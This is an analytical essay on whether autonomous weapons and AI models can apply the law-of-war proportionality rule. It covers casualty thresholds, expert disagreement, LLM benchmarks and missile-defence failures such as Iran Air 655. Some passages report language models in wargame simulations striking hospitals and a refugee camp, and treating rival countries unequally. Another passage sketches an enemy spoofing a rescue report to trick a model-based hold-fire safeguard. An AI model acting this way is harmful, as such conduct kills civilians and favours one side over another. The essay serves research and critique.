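The commander might instead use an average. If 70% of launchers are loaded and justify up to eight civilian casualties each, and the rest justify one, the average limit is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9. The drone could then attack any launcher if the attack was expected to cause five casualties, although in three cases out of ten the launcher would be empty. Because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, this might be defensible if nobody could tell the launchers apart. If a second drone could check for missiles first, the duty to take precautions would probably require the commander to send it. The commander could also attach a condition to the limit, such as that the launcher had fired in the past six hours.

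Some lawyers refuse to value targets in civilian lives. Louise Doswald-Beck, who edited the *San Remo Manual*, has said it is impossible to state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Daniele Amoroso, a specialist in autonomous weapons, fears that such figures would trivialise the assessment. Zając replies that nobody can defend a limit of exactly 241, but reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive and that killing one usually is not. He also points out that artillery shells and torpedoes take time to arrive, so every commander who fires one assumes that the target will keep its value for at least a short while. These are good answers to the claim that nobody can ever set a limit beforehand, but they don't establish how long a limit remains valid. In the example, the limit was no longer valid after one night.

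### Winter's utilitarian calculation

Winter would supply the missing common unit by counting both military gain and civilian harm in lives wherever possible, so that the value of an attack is the deaths and injuries it prevents. He argues that proportionality is a form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Jeremy Bentham, who developed the theory in the eighteenth century, proposed adding up all the pleasures and pains an action would cause. Winter would replace pleasure with military gain and pain with civilian harm.

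Bentham listed seven features for measuring a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, whether it will lead to more of the same, whether it will lead to the opposite, and how many people it affects. Winter offers these as a starting point and leaves the final algorithm to states. Officers, lawyers and ethicists would set the weights before a conflict, and the weapon would only apply them.

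With invented numbers, the calculation for the destroyer might look like this. There is a 50% chance that it will fire again, an 80% chance that the defenders' missile would prevent this, and another salvo would kill 30 people on average:

lives saved = 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12

On the other side are the 1.65 expected casualties on the freighter. Suppose a third of them would die, and the people who set the weights count an injury as one-fifth of a death:

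harm = 0.55 + (1.10 × 0.2) = 0.77

The gain is more than 15 times the harm. But if the destroyer is about to withdraw and the chance of another salvo is only 2%, the gain falls to 0.48, which is less than the harm. The answer depends mainly on a guess about the enemy captain's intentions, which the software has no special ability to make. The guess would be far harder for an attack on a supply truck or for a diversionary raid, where any lives saved depend on the course of later battles.

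The comparison to Bentham is also flawed, because he counted everybody. If the missile would kill 60 of the destroyer's sailors, a utilitarian would add those deaths to the harm and, on these numbers, advise against firing. Proportionality leaves them out because enemy sailors are lawful targets. The law also does not require an attacker to save more lives than the attack takes, as it only prohibits excessive harm. Winter overstates his case when he says that proportionality is simply a utilitarian principle, though software could still use a calculation like his as one test.

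Winter defends putting numbers on lives by observing that governments already do so. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million when deciding which safety measures were worth their cost. But officials use such figures to compare small reductions in risk for their own public, which is different from deciding how many foreign civilians a missile may kill. Winter's argument for openness is better. At present, an officer who may be tired, frightened or loyal to the troops under fire judges privately how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth. If states had to write that ratio down, outsiders could criticise it, and governments could agree to give more weight to civilian lives.

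### Casualty thresholds in practice

Armed forces have already tried setting numerical thresholds for civilian casualties. The United States used the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the threshold in the 2015 rulebook. It was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In later conflicts, according to Gisel, such thresholds fell from double to single figures and sometimes to zero.

The threshold determined who had to decide on a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. Experts at the 2016 meeting saw benefits in sending difficult cases to senior officers, including more experience, better legal advice and distance from the stress of battle. Some pointed out that this only moves the problem, since senior officers have no definition of "excessive" either. Some coalitions also had a loophole that let a country without such a rule carry out the strike when another country's forces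 needed higher approval.

Israel's reported limits in Gaza seem to have worked differently. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that early in the war the army had allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas fighter whom an AI system called Lavender had marked. The officers said the army had accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting some senior commanders. In December 2024 *The New York Times* described an order, issued on 7 October 2023, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians each. The newspaper found that the limit in earlier Gaza conflicts had often been zero and had rarely reached ten.

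The Israeli military disputed much of this. It told +972 and *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that it assessed each target individually for military advantage and expected harm, and that it did not strike when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to *The New York Times* that it had changed its rules after 7 October but said it had consistently acted within the law. Both reports give a limit of about 20, but neither the limit nor the military's denial shows how carefully officers assessed strikes below it.

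That care determines whether a threshold helps officers apply the proportionality rule or replaces it. Suppose the limit is 20 and an officer expects a strike on a junior fighter to kill 19 civilians. If the officer must still judge whether the military advantage of killing this fighter justifies 19 civilian deaths, the limit is an additional safeguard. If the officer approves the strike because 19 is below the limit, nobody has weighed the harm from this strike against its advantage. Even where the orders require a separate assessment, people tend to judge amounts against the first figure they see. An officer who has just read "20" may find 12 deaths moderate and make less effort to avoid them.

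An autonomous weapon with a preset limit on civilian harm cannot separately assess whether each attack is proportionate. It fires once its estimate of the harm falls below the limit. The limit must therefore account for everything relevant to that judgement, including the type of target, the place, the time and the current state of the battle. A single limit applied to every junior fighter in a territory for several weeks could not do so.

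### Can software do the weighing?

Critics of these schemes accept that computers are good at arithmetic but doubt that proportionality is an arithmetical question. The law professor Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, argues that it requires qualitative judgements and that states have never agreed on values for programmers to use. He gives the example of a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. The general thought the civilians should have known the compound had become a target because insurgents had been openly carrying weapons in and out. Wagner finds this reasoning debatable at the very least, and asks whose analysis programmers should copy if a senior officer can apply the law so questionably.

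Van den Boogaard is more optimistic about part of the task. He thinks complex algorithms may learn to reliably assess what destroying a target would contribute to an operation. But he doubts they could take in the whole context as a human mind does, especially when civilians are nearby and the situation is changing quickly.

Their argument is most convincing about facts that nobody thought to list. Commanders compare each case with past battles, training exercises and what they know about the area. If the freighter lowers its boats to pick up sailors from the water, an officer can see that this matters even if no rule mentions it. Software can only weigh the variables it has, and people may come to treat whatever it leaves out as unimportant. During the Vietnam War, the US military used computers to score how secure each village was. The scores were based partly on subjective and sometimes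 manipulated ratings, and failed to show what was happening in the villages.

The main reply is that a machine doesn't have to find the one correct balance, because human commanders don't have to either. Several participants in the 2016 meeting thought that two officers could value the same target differently without either being unreasonable, but that commanders share a sense of the outer limit. A machine would then comply if it fired only within that limit. Suppose ten experienced officers each state the most civilian casualties they would accept for destroying a loaded missile launcher, and their answers range from 3 to 25. A machine with a limit of 3 would fire only when all ten would have approved. This would satisfy even Haque's stricter rule, at least if the ten were a fair sample of reasonable officers.

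Critics also sometimes compare the machine with an officer who has time, staff and a lawyer. Troops in an ambush may be unable to raise their heads to look for civilians. The experts at the meeting acknowledged that soldiers under fire typically lack both the information and the opportunity to make a full assessment. A cautious limit set the day before by a well-advised commander could protect civilians better than a frightened soldier's guess.

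This reply works for clear cases where the target's value is stable. It answers Wagner's point about disagreement, because a programmer who uses the lowest reasonable limit does not have to decide which officer is right. Wagner accepts autonomous weapons only against remote targets with minimal risk to civilians, and Zając shows that commanders could safely go somewhat further.

The reply does not solve the problem of missing facts. All ten officers approved three casualties for a loaded launcher, but that does not show they would accept any for an empty one. A low limit means fewer people die when the machine misunderstands the situation, but even one death is excessive if the attack gains nothing. The lowest limit would also make the machine hold fire in middle cases, where reasonable officers disagree. Sometimes that would be a serious mistake, as with the radar guiding missiles towards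 the city.

In the strait, the destroyer has just fired on a city of 300,000 people and may do so again. Almost any reasonable commander would accept 1.65 expected casualties to stop it, and probably the five or six expected if the freighter is inside the weapon's radius. An officer could set a limit of six expected casualties for attacking the destroyer in the next ten minutes, and software could apply that limit faster than a person. But suppose four minutes later a fire has wrecked the destroyer's launchers, its crew are jumping into the sea, and the freighter has turned towards them to help. Unless the software can recognise what has changed, it will still apply the limit of six and allow the defenders' missile to be launched.

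## How well people and AI models make the judgement

An officer chose the limit of six expected casualties that the software in the strait uses. Another officer with the same information might have chosen two, or sixty. If people set the limits and machines apply them, civilians' safety depends on how much those limits vary from person to person. People's choices are also the standard that any machine would have to meet.

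### Two imaginary attacks

Writers on proportionality have mostly assumed that an armed force can follow the rule if it wants to. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested this assumption on 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), in the *European Journal of International Law*, presents the same experiment.

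Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The researchers told them that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same result, so the only question left was whether the harm was excessive. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate had four options. They could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

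Academics and officers usually named a number, while the public split fairly evenly between naming one and choosing either extreme. On average, the academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires if the headquarters is worth more. They understood the principle but disagreed widely about the numbers. The table gives the median answer of those who named a number, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

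| Group | Deaths accepted, headquarters | Deaths accepted, air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

If analysts had expected the attack on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, at least half of these academics would have allowed it, and at least half of these officers would not have. A few participants named very large numbers, which raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448.

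Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality made more difference. Americans, both academics and officers, tended to accept more deaths than non-Americans and agreed less with one another. The researchers measured disagreement by dividing the range of the middle half of answers by the median. For all officers judging the headquarters, this gives (200 − 30) ÷ 50 = 3.4. The researchers would have called a group's answers reasonably reliable at a ratio of 1 or less, a cut-off they chose themselves. For the headquarters, non-American academics came close, at 1.15, but American officers were at 5.43, which would be too high by almost any standard.

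The researchers also tested for bias by asking some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians, to see whether the figure would influence their judgement. It influenced the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among officers. This is mildly reassuring about casualty thresholds, since an officer who reads "20" in his orders may be less swayed by it than a civilian would be. But the researchers divided 234 officers among six versions of the experiment, so they could have missed a modest effect.

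### Why the experts disagreed

In a reply published with the 2019 report, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the disagreement partly to the rule's vagueness and partly to conflicting moral intuitions. He also thinks participants differed over how much military advantage the attacks would bring. A short description leaves readers to guess how badly the enemy would fight without its headquarters. Real commanders have intelligence staff to help estimate this, so their answers might vary somewhat less.

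Kremnitzer suggests that commanders could reduce the disagreement by asking how many of their own civilians they would accept losing if the enemy attacked a similar target for a similar advantage. This would expose an officer who values foreign lives less, but it would not help if two officers valued all lives equally and disagreed about the value of the headquarters.

Another law professor, Amichai Cohen, replies that some lawyers think the drafters of the rule left "excessive" vague on purpose. On this view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. Cohen notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had not taken all precautions. He writes that no court has convicted anyone merely because the number of civilian deaths was too high.

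*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment on the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, supports the more encouraging half of the results. It found that the judgements of 331 legal experts responded to the facts that ought to matter. *In Bello Proportionality* (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), by three of the researchers who ran the headquarters experiment, returns to that experiment's results without running a new one. It argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance, and suggests turning to virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do.

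The results also weaken the case for giving the machine the lowest limit that any officer would accept, which looked promising with ten invented officers. A quarter of the real officers who named a number for the headquarters chose 30 or fewer, and in a large enough group somebody will probably choose zero. Whoever sets the machine's limit must then decide which answers are too cautious to count, and reasonable people will disagree about that too. Asking experts works better at the extremes. Statman and colleagues believe experts can reliably recognise when an attack's harm is plainly excessive, though most real attacks fall in between.

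### Heller's imperfect soldier

The participants answered in safety, but commanders often have to decide when they are frightened or exhausted. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), thinks critics of autonomous weapons forget this. He says they compare the machine with someone who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps anger out of his decisions and reliably carries them out. He argues that decades of psychological research show that no such person exists.

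He groups the weaknesses into cognitive and social biases, physical limits, the constraints of the situation, and negative emotions. An officer who already suspects the fishing boat may see its drifting as a trick rather than a sign of a broken engine. A tired radar operator misses signals that a rested one would catch. Fear can make an ambiguous contact look like an attack, and the crew that shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988 believed they were defending their ship. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels.

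Critics often reply that people can also feel compassion. Heller thinks stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

His criticism of the idealised soldier is convincing, but his conclusion also needs evidence about machines. Showing that a weapon would judge proportionality better than a tired officer would require testing both on the same cases. Fear and fatigue explain only some bad judgements. The officers in the headquarters experiment disagreed widely even though they were not under fire. Using a machine can remove fear from the moment of firing, but people still have to decide how many civilian deaths an attack on a headquarters would justify.

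Like Wood, Heller stresses that only people decide to attack, because the weapon carries out rules people programmed into it. Those people may be biased. If an officer who cares little about the enemy's civilians sets the limit at 60, every weapon with that limit will reflect his indifference. But, as Winter argued, others can at least criticise a written limit.

Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate machine. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine cannot treat a decision to kill with the seriousness it requires. Heller answers that a person has made that decision by choosing which kinds of target the weapon will attack. This answer is more convincing for a warship on the open sea than for a building whose occupants nobody has considered individually.

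### Stating the rule

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, are trained on vast amounts of text and can discuss situations they were not specifically programmed to handle. This makes them the obvious candidates for the parts of the judgement that a ship classifier cannot make. Researchers have tested whether they can state the law, apply it evenly and choose lawful actions as a conflict develops. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another.

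*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models know the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military texts. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Each question had three options, so guessing would have scored about 33%.

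One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The other options are that no civilian casualties are ever acceptable and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection.

A model can therefore answer correctly without indicating whether 15 casualties would be excessive. In the headquarters experiment, most academics and officers also avoided both extremes, but the middle half of the academics' answers ranged from 50 deaths to 500. The multiple-choice test covers avoiding the extremes, which people already do well. Some of its "proportionality" questions concern a different rule, about how much force soldiers may use in self-defence.

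Johns and colleagues found that models were less reliable at weighing competing values or resolving ambiguity than at picking out facts. They regard a high score as evidence that a model can answer structured questions competently, not that it is ready for autonomous use. Their test does not include deceptive enemies, unreliable sensors or long sequences of decisions.

### Applying it evenly

A fair judge would reach the same conclusion if the two sides swapped places. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models do this in *Poli-Bias*. They gave the models pairs of imaginary war crimes and other violations of international law, with identical facts but the countries' roles swapped. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity and argue for each side. The study tested seven models that anyone can download, using 5,600 pairs of prompts in total.

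Another language model compared the two answers on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. It scored each pair of answers from 0, for equal treatment, to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than invented countries or peaceful neighbours such as France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The answers were most uneven for China and Taiwan, and for Russia and Ukraine.

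Some of this came from models rejecting a question's premise. In 22.3% of the pairs involving rival countries, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the described events when one country was the attacker but accepted them when the other was. A commander who asked it about an attack might get a legal analysis or a denial that the attack had happened, depending on which country had attacked.

The models' answers differed substantially even when the researchers reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt and kept the countries the same. Swapping rival countries increased the difference by another 1.24 points. The researchers didn't ask the models to choose targets, and they had no human comparison group. Officers might also judge their allies more kindly than their enemies. But an armed force could not rely on a model's answer about proportionality if rewording the first sentence might change it.

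### Choosing under pressure

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulations each of an invented air conflict, split between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, six imaginary nations, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on hospitals.

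He counted strikes on civilian targets, which break the rule of distinction, and strikes on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations. He gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. He used these figures to calculate the average harm per strike and the worst strike in each simulation.

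| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation contained 252 actions if all six nations used their three actions every turn. On that assumption, even LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in only about 1.4% of actions, but those targets included a refugee camp and a hospital. The average casualty figure per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, or they may have been responding to a war that they had escalated themselves.

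Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison. His casualty figures don't measure proportionality, because he didn't score the military advantage of each strike.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on more realistic cases. It asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models scored the answers using checklists that military law experts had drawn up from the legal rules. When a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the law 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. The three small models, which could run on a laptop, scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, more than any other type.

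Most violations seem to have begun when a model failed to recognise that a legal limit applied. Five of the models could also reason step by step before answering. Doing so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and often led them to write down the legal limits before choosing an action.

The models made worse decisions when information was missing or contradictory. When the researchers removed 40% of the sentences from each scenario, Claude's score for military decision-making fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on a scale of 0 to 1. When they replaced 40% of the facts with conflicting reports, it fell to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming more cautious. These scores measure tactics, such as timing and the choice of targets, so they don't show how far legal compliance fell, but a commander with a mistaken picture of the battle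 is unlikely to judge military advantage well.

The score of 92% measures agreement with the experts' checklists. If the academics in the headquarters experiment had written those checklists, some would have approved an attack that others rejected. Two of the three models that scored the answers were also the two best performers, though the checklists limited their freedom in scoring. In a separate check on 27 scenarios, five models matched the verdicts of human experts 88.9% of the time with a checklist and 71.1% without one. They were much better at applying criteria written by people than at making the legal judgement themselves.

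None of these researchers asked models how many deaths they would accept for the headquarters or the air base. Asking a model hundreds of times, with small changes of wording, would show whether its answers varied less than the officers' did, but not whether they were right.

### Narrow and general systems compared

A narrow system is much easier to check than a language model. Suppose a drone's final program uses only the type of target, out of three, and the expected casualties, from 0 to 50. A tester could run all 153 possible combinations of inputs in a second. The program will respond to each combination the same way in battle, though the test doesn't check whether the camera has identified the target correctly. Nobody can list every message that a language model might receive, and Abboud and colleagues' rewording experiment shows how much the phrasing can matter.

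The drawback of this predictability is that the system can miss relevant facts, as the drone did when it fired at an empty missile launcher. Just Security raises a similar concern that a statistical model of civilian casualties would probably miss particularly vulnerable people whom a human analyst might notice. A language model could read a report that the enemy's missile depot had been destroyed and infer that the launcher might be empty. That ability is the best reason to use one, but it helps only if the report is true.

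HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, reports that armed forces already use software to help identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage. There is less evidence about the rest of the judgement.

| Part of the judgement | Narrow system | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a ship or building | Often works in good conditions, less well in bad weather or against a disguise | Not tested here, because the scenarios were written descriptions |
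| Estimate civilian harm | Handles the geometry and arithmetic if the map and number of occupants are right | Not tested separately |
| State the rule | Has no need to, because programmers turn the rule into instructions | 81–95% on Johns and colleagues' questions |
| Notice that a legal limit applies | Only limits that programmers have listed | About 90% for the best model in Li and colleagues' test, 25–30% for small ones |
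| Treat both sides alike | Yes, if the program and its data ignore nationality | Uneven in all seven models that Abboud and colleagues tested |
| Weigh harm against advantage in a close case | Applies a limit that people have chosen | No test has shown this, and human experts disagree too |

The models small enough to fit inside a weapon are the least reliable. On a laptop with a powerful graphics chip, the small models in Li and colleagues' test took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing them to use less memory cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, but compliance with the law fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. In ninety seconds, the defenders in the strait could get several answers, but most would be unlawful when a legal limit applied. A large model on a distant server would do better if the enemy had not jammed the link.

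The defenders could combine the two kinds of system. A narrow program would apply the officer's limit of six, while a large language model read incoming messages and made the program hold fire if something important had changed. If the coastguard reported that the freighter was picking up survivors, the model could stop the missile. The enemy captain could exploit this by broadcasting a false report of a rescue just before his destroyer fired again.

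## Intercepting a missile aimed at a populated place

The six missiles flying towards the port city have nobody aboard, and they will probably kill people unless the defenders intercept them. Since the 1980s, armed forces have had systems that can intercept missiles automatically. These systems and their crews have also shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft.

### From launch to impact

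Interception follows much the same steps whether the defenders are protecting a ship or a city.

1. **Detect.** A radar picks up a new object, or a satellite picks up the heat of a launch.
2. **Track.** Repeated measurements give the object's speed, height and direction.
3. **Classify.** Software compares the track with the typical behaviour of missiles, drones and aircraft.
4. **Predict the impact point.** The computer projects the path forward to the ground.
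5. **Decide whether to engage.** A person or a preset rule settles whether the object is worth an interceptor.
6. **Fire.** The interceptor flies to a predicted meeting point and corrects its course on the way.
7. **Assess.** The radar shows whether the object has broken up or is still coming.
8. **Fire again**, if there is time.

The fourth step is easiest for rockets and simple ballistic missiles, because they burn their fuel early and then coast like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance R away stays in the air for √(2R ÷ g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 90 seconds for a range of 40 kilometres and about four minutes for 300 kilometres. Israel's civil defence authorities tell people to reach shelter within 15 seconds of a siren in Sderot, beside Gaza, and within about 90 seconds in Tel Aviv.

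Early predictions are rough. Range grows with the square of speed, so a 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 2% of the range. For the 40-kilometre rocket this is 800 metres, so a rocket predicted to land in a field could hit a block of flats. The radar can reduce the error by tracking for longer, but that leaves less time to fire.

Iron Dome, the system Israel has used against rockets since 2011, relies heavily on this prediction. If the computer predicts that a rocket will land in the sea or on open ground, the battery normally does not fire at it. This saves interceptors, which cost far more than most of the rockets, and avoids scattering wreckage needlessly.

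Somebody has to decide beforehand which areas count as populated. In 2014 residents and civil rights groups complained that Iron Dome treated Bedouin villages in the Negev desert as open ground. The Israeli state does not recognise these villages, and a rocket killed a man in one of them that July. Predicting the impact point accurately doesn't protect people if the system treats their village as empty land. Somebody also has to set the acceptable risk. If 95% of the likely impact area is fields and 5% is a village, the computer needs a rule for whether 5% is enough to justify firing.

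Cruise missiles are harder to predict because they fly under power and can turn. Radar may also detect them late. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from a radar 20 metres up until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in less than half a minute at three times the speed of sound.

### Automatic and manual modes

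The US Army's Patriot system fires interceptors from the ground, and the US Navy's Aegis system fires them from cruisers and destroyers. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) classes both as human-supervised autonomous weapons, meaning that an operator can override them. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, explains that their automatic modes are meant for raids too large for human operators to handle. Operators can quickly take back control of both systems, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

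In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it.

Aegis crews prepare their system with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a track's position, speed, height, category and response to identification signals. A hypothetical statement might order the system to engage any track that is inbound, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and not returning a friendly identification signal. The crew write these rules before a deployment and should revise them when the ship moves to an area with different threats. As with Zając's price tags, people make a judgement in advance and the machine applies it.

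In practice, the Navy has been reluctant to let Aegis fire by itself. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), its crews put a human decision before each engagement, and a keyed switch can disable the missile launchers. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and found two reasons for this reluctance. They believed that a decision to kill belongs to the captain, and they did not fully trust the system. Many did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted, and they knew that radar near a coast can show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do. The Army was more willing to let Patriot fire under supervision, partly because it expected a narrower range of threats.

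### Why interception is the best case for autonomy

A missile is a military objective by nature and has no crew who might surrender. Its path is also strong evidence of what it is. An enemy can disguise a vessel as a fishing boat, but few civilian objects fall towards a city from the edge of space. Holding fire when in doubt at least protects the people aboard the drifting boat, but it may let a missile kill people in the city.

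Human approval also takes time. Montgomery imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea with its launch key turned off. Supersonic missiles hit it less than five seconds after the crew sound the alarm. The times above suggest that this fictional scenario is plausible.

Suppose each missile in the strait flies a 27-kilometre path to the city at 300 metres per second, which takes 90 seconds. An interceptor launched from the edge of the city averages 900 metres per second, so the two approach each other at 1.2 kilometres per second. If software launches the interceptor after 20 seconds, they meet about 16 kilometres from the city. If it misses, a second interceptor launched after a five-second assessment can reach the missile about 11 kilometres from the city.

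Now suppose an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the first launch. The first interceptor would meet the missile 9 kilometres from the city, and the second less than 6 kilometres from it. The defenders still get two shots, but they have less room for another failure, and the wreckage is more likely to land on houses. With six missiles in the air, the officer would have to make several of these decisions at once.

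All of this assumes that the object really is a missile.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Iranian air force also used that airfield and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule and flying almost directly towards the ship.

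The first serious mistake was misidentifying the airliner. Military aircraft and airliners carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The airliner was sending a civilian code, Mode III. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator on the Vincennes also got a Mode II reply, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and it would not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

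Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing, as the ship's own data showed. Three other people in the room also believed it was descending, and investigators never satisfactorily explained the error. Repeated radio warnings had gone unanswered, and the captain decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles destroyed the airliner about nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard. Montgomery quotes the investigating admiral's estimate that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding.

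Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that, given what the captain believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". He argued that neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and an attacker could have used a civilian code as a disguise. But the captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. His ship had less advanced radar but was not in a gun battle.

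The first public account was also wrong. Crowe had said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Montgomery writes that the 290 people might have lived had the crew relied on the machine, and Work thinks better software for combining data might have prevented the attack. Software could plausibly have prevented the crew from misreading the altitude. Crowe recommended a display that would label aircraft as ascending or descending, which is simple for software to do. But Aegis in 1988 could not identify aircraft types, and its designers had never claimed it could. If an automatic mode had followed the rule Crowe described, it would have treated an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military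 airfield as hostile, and might have fired even if every measurement was correct.

A rule against firing on climbing aircraft that transmit civilian codes would have saved Iran Air 655. But the Iranian air force could have exploited the rule by having its aircraft climb and transmit those codes as they approached an American ship. Defenders have the same problem with disguised boats.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

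On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software itself had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A British military inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the communications equipment that could have given its operators a fuller picture of the airspace. A steeply descending aircraft that gave no friendly reply therefore fitted the criteria for a missile, and the operators had little other information to check that classification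 against.

A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. The Army had begun investigating the Tornado's loss but kept running Patriot the same way, according to Montgomery, because it thought another accident was unlikely. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Commanders then told the crews to stop using the fully automatic modes.

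According to Montgomery's summary of its report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later blamed three problems. The identification system performed poorly, operators did not have a shared picture of the airspace, and the Army had not adapted Patriot's software and procedures well enough to the conditions in Iraq. The panel also noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, because in a heavy missile attack they would have to.

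But they faced a different kind of war. In its first 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, which sounds like a very low error rate. Yet two of the eleven objects that Patriot engaged, nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft. This is the problem of the 50-ship strait again, with many more innocent objects and very few hostile ones. (The count is rough, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery.)

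The operators, who were supposed to be the safeguard, saw an aircraft labelled as a missile on their screen, had too little time to question the label, and had been trained not to. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, had accurate data and overrode it with their own interpretation. Requiring a person to approve each shot would address neither failure unless that person had another source of information and time to use it.

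### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

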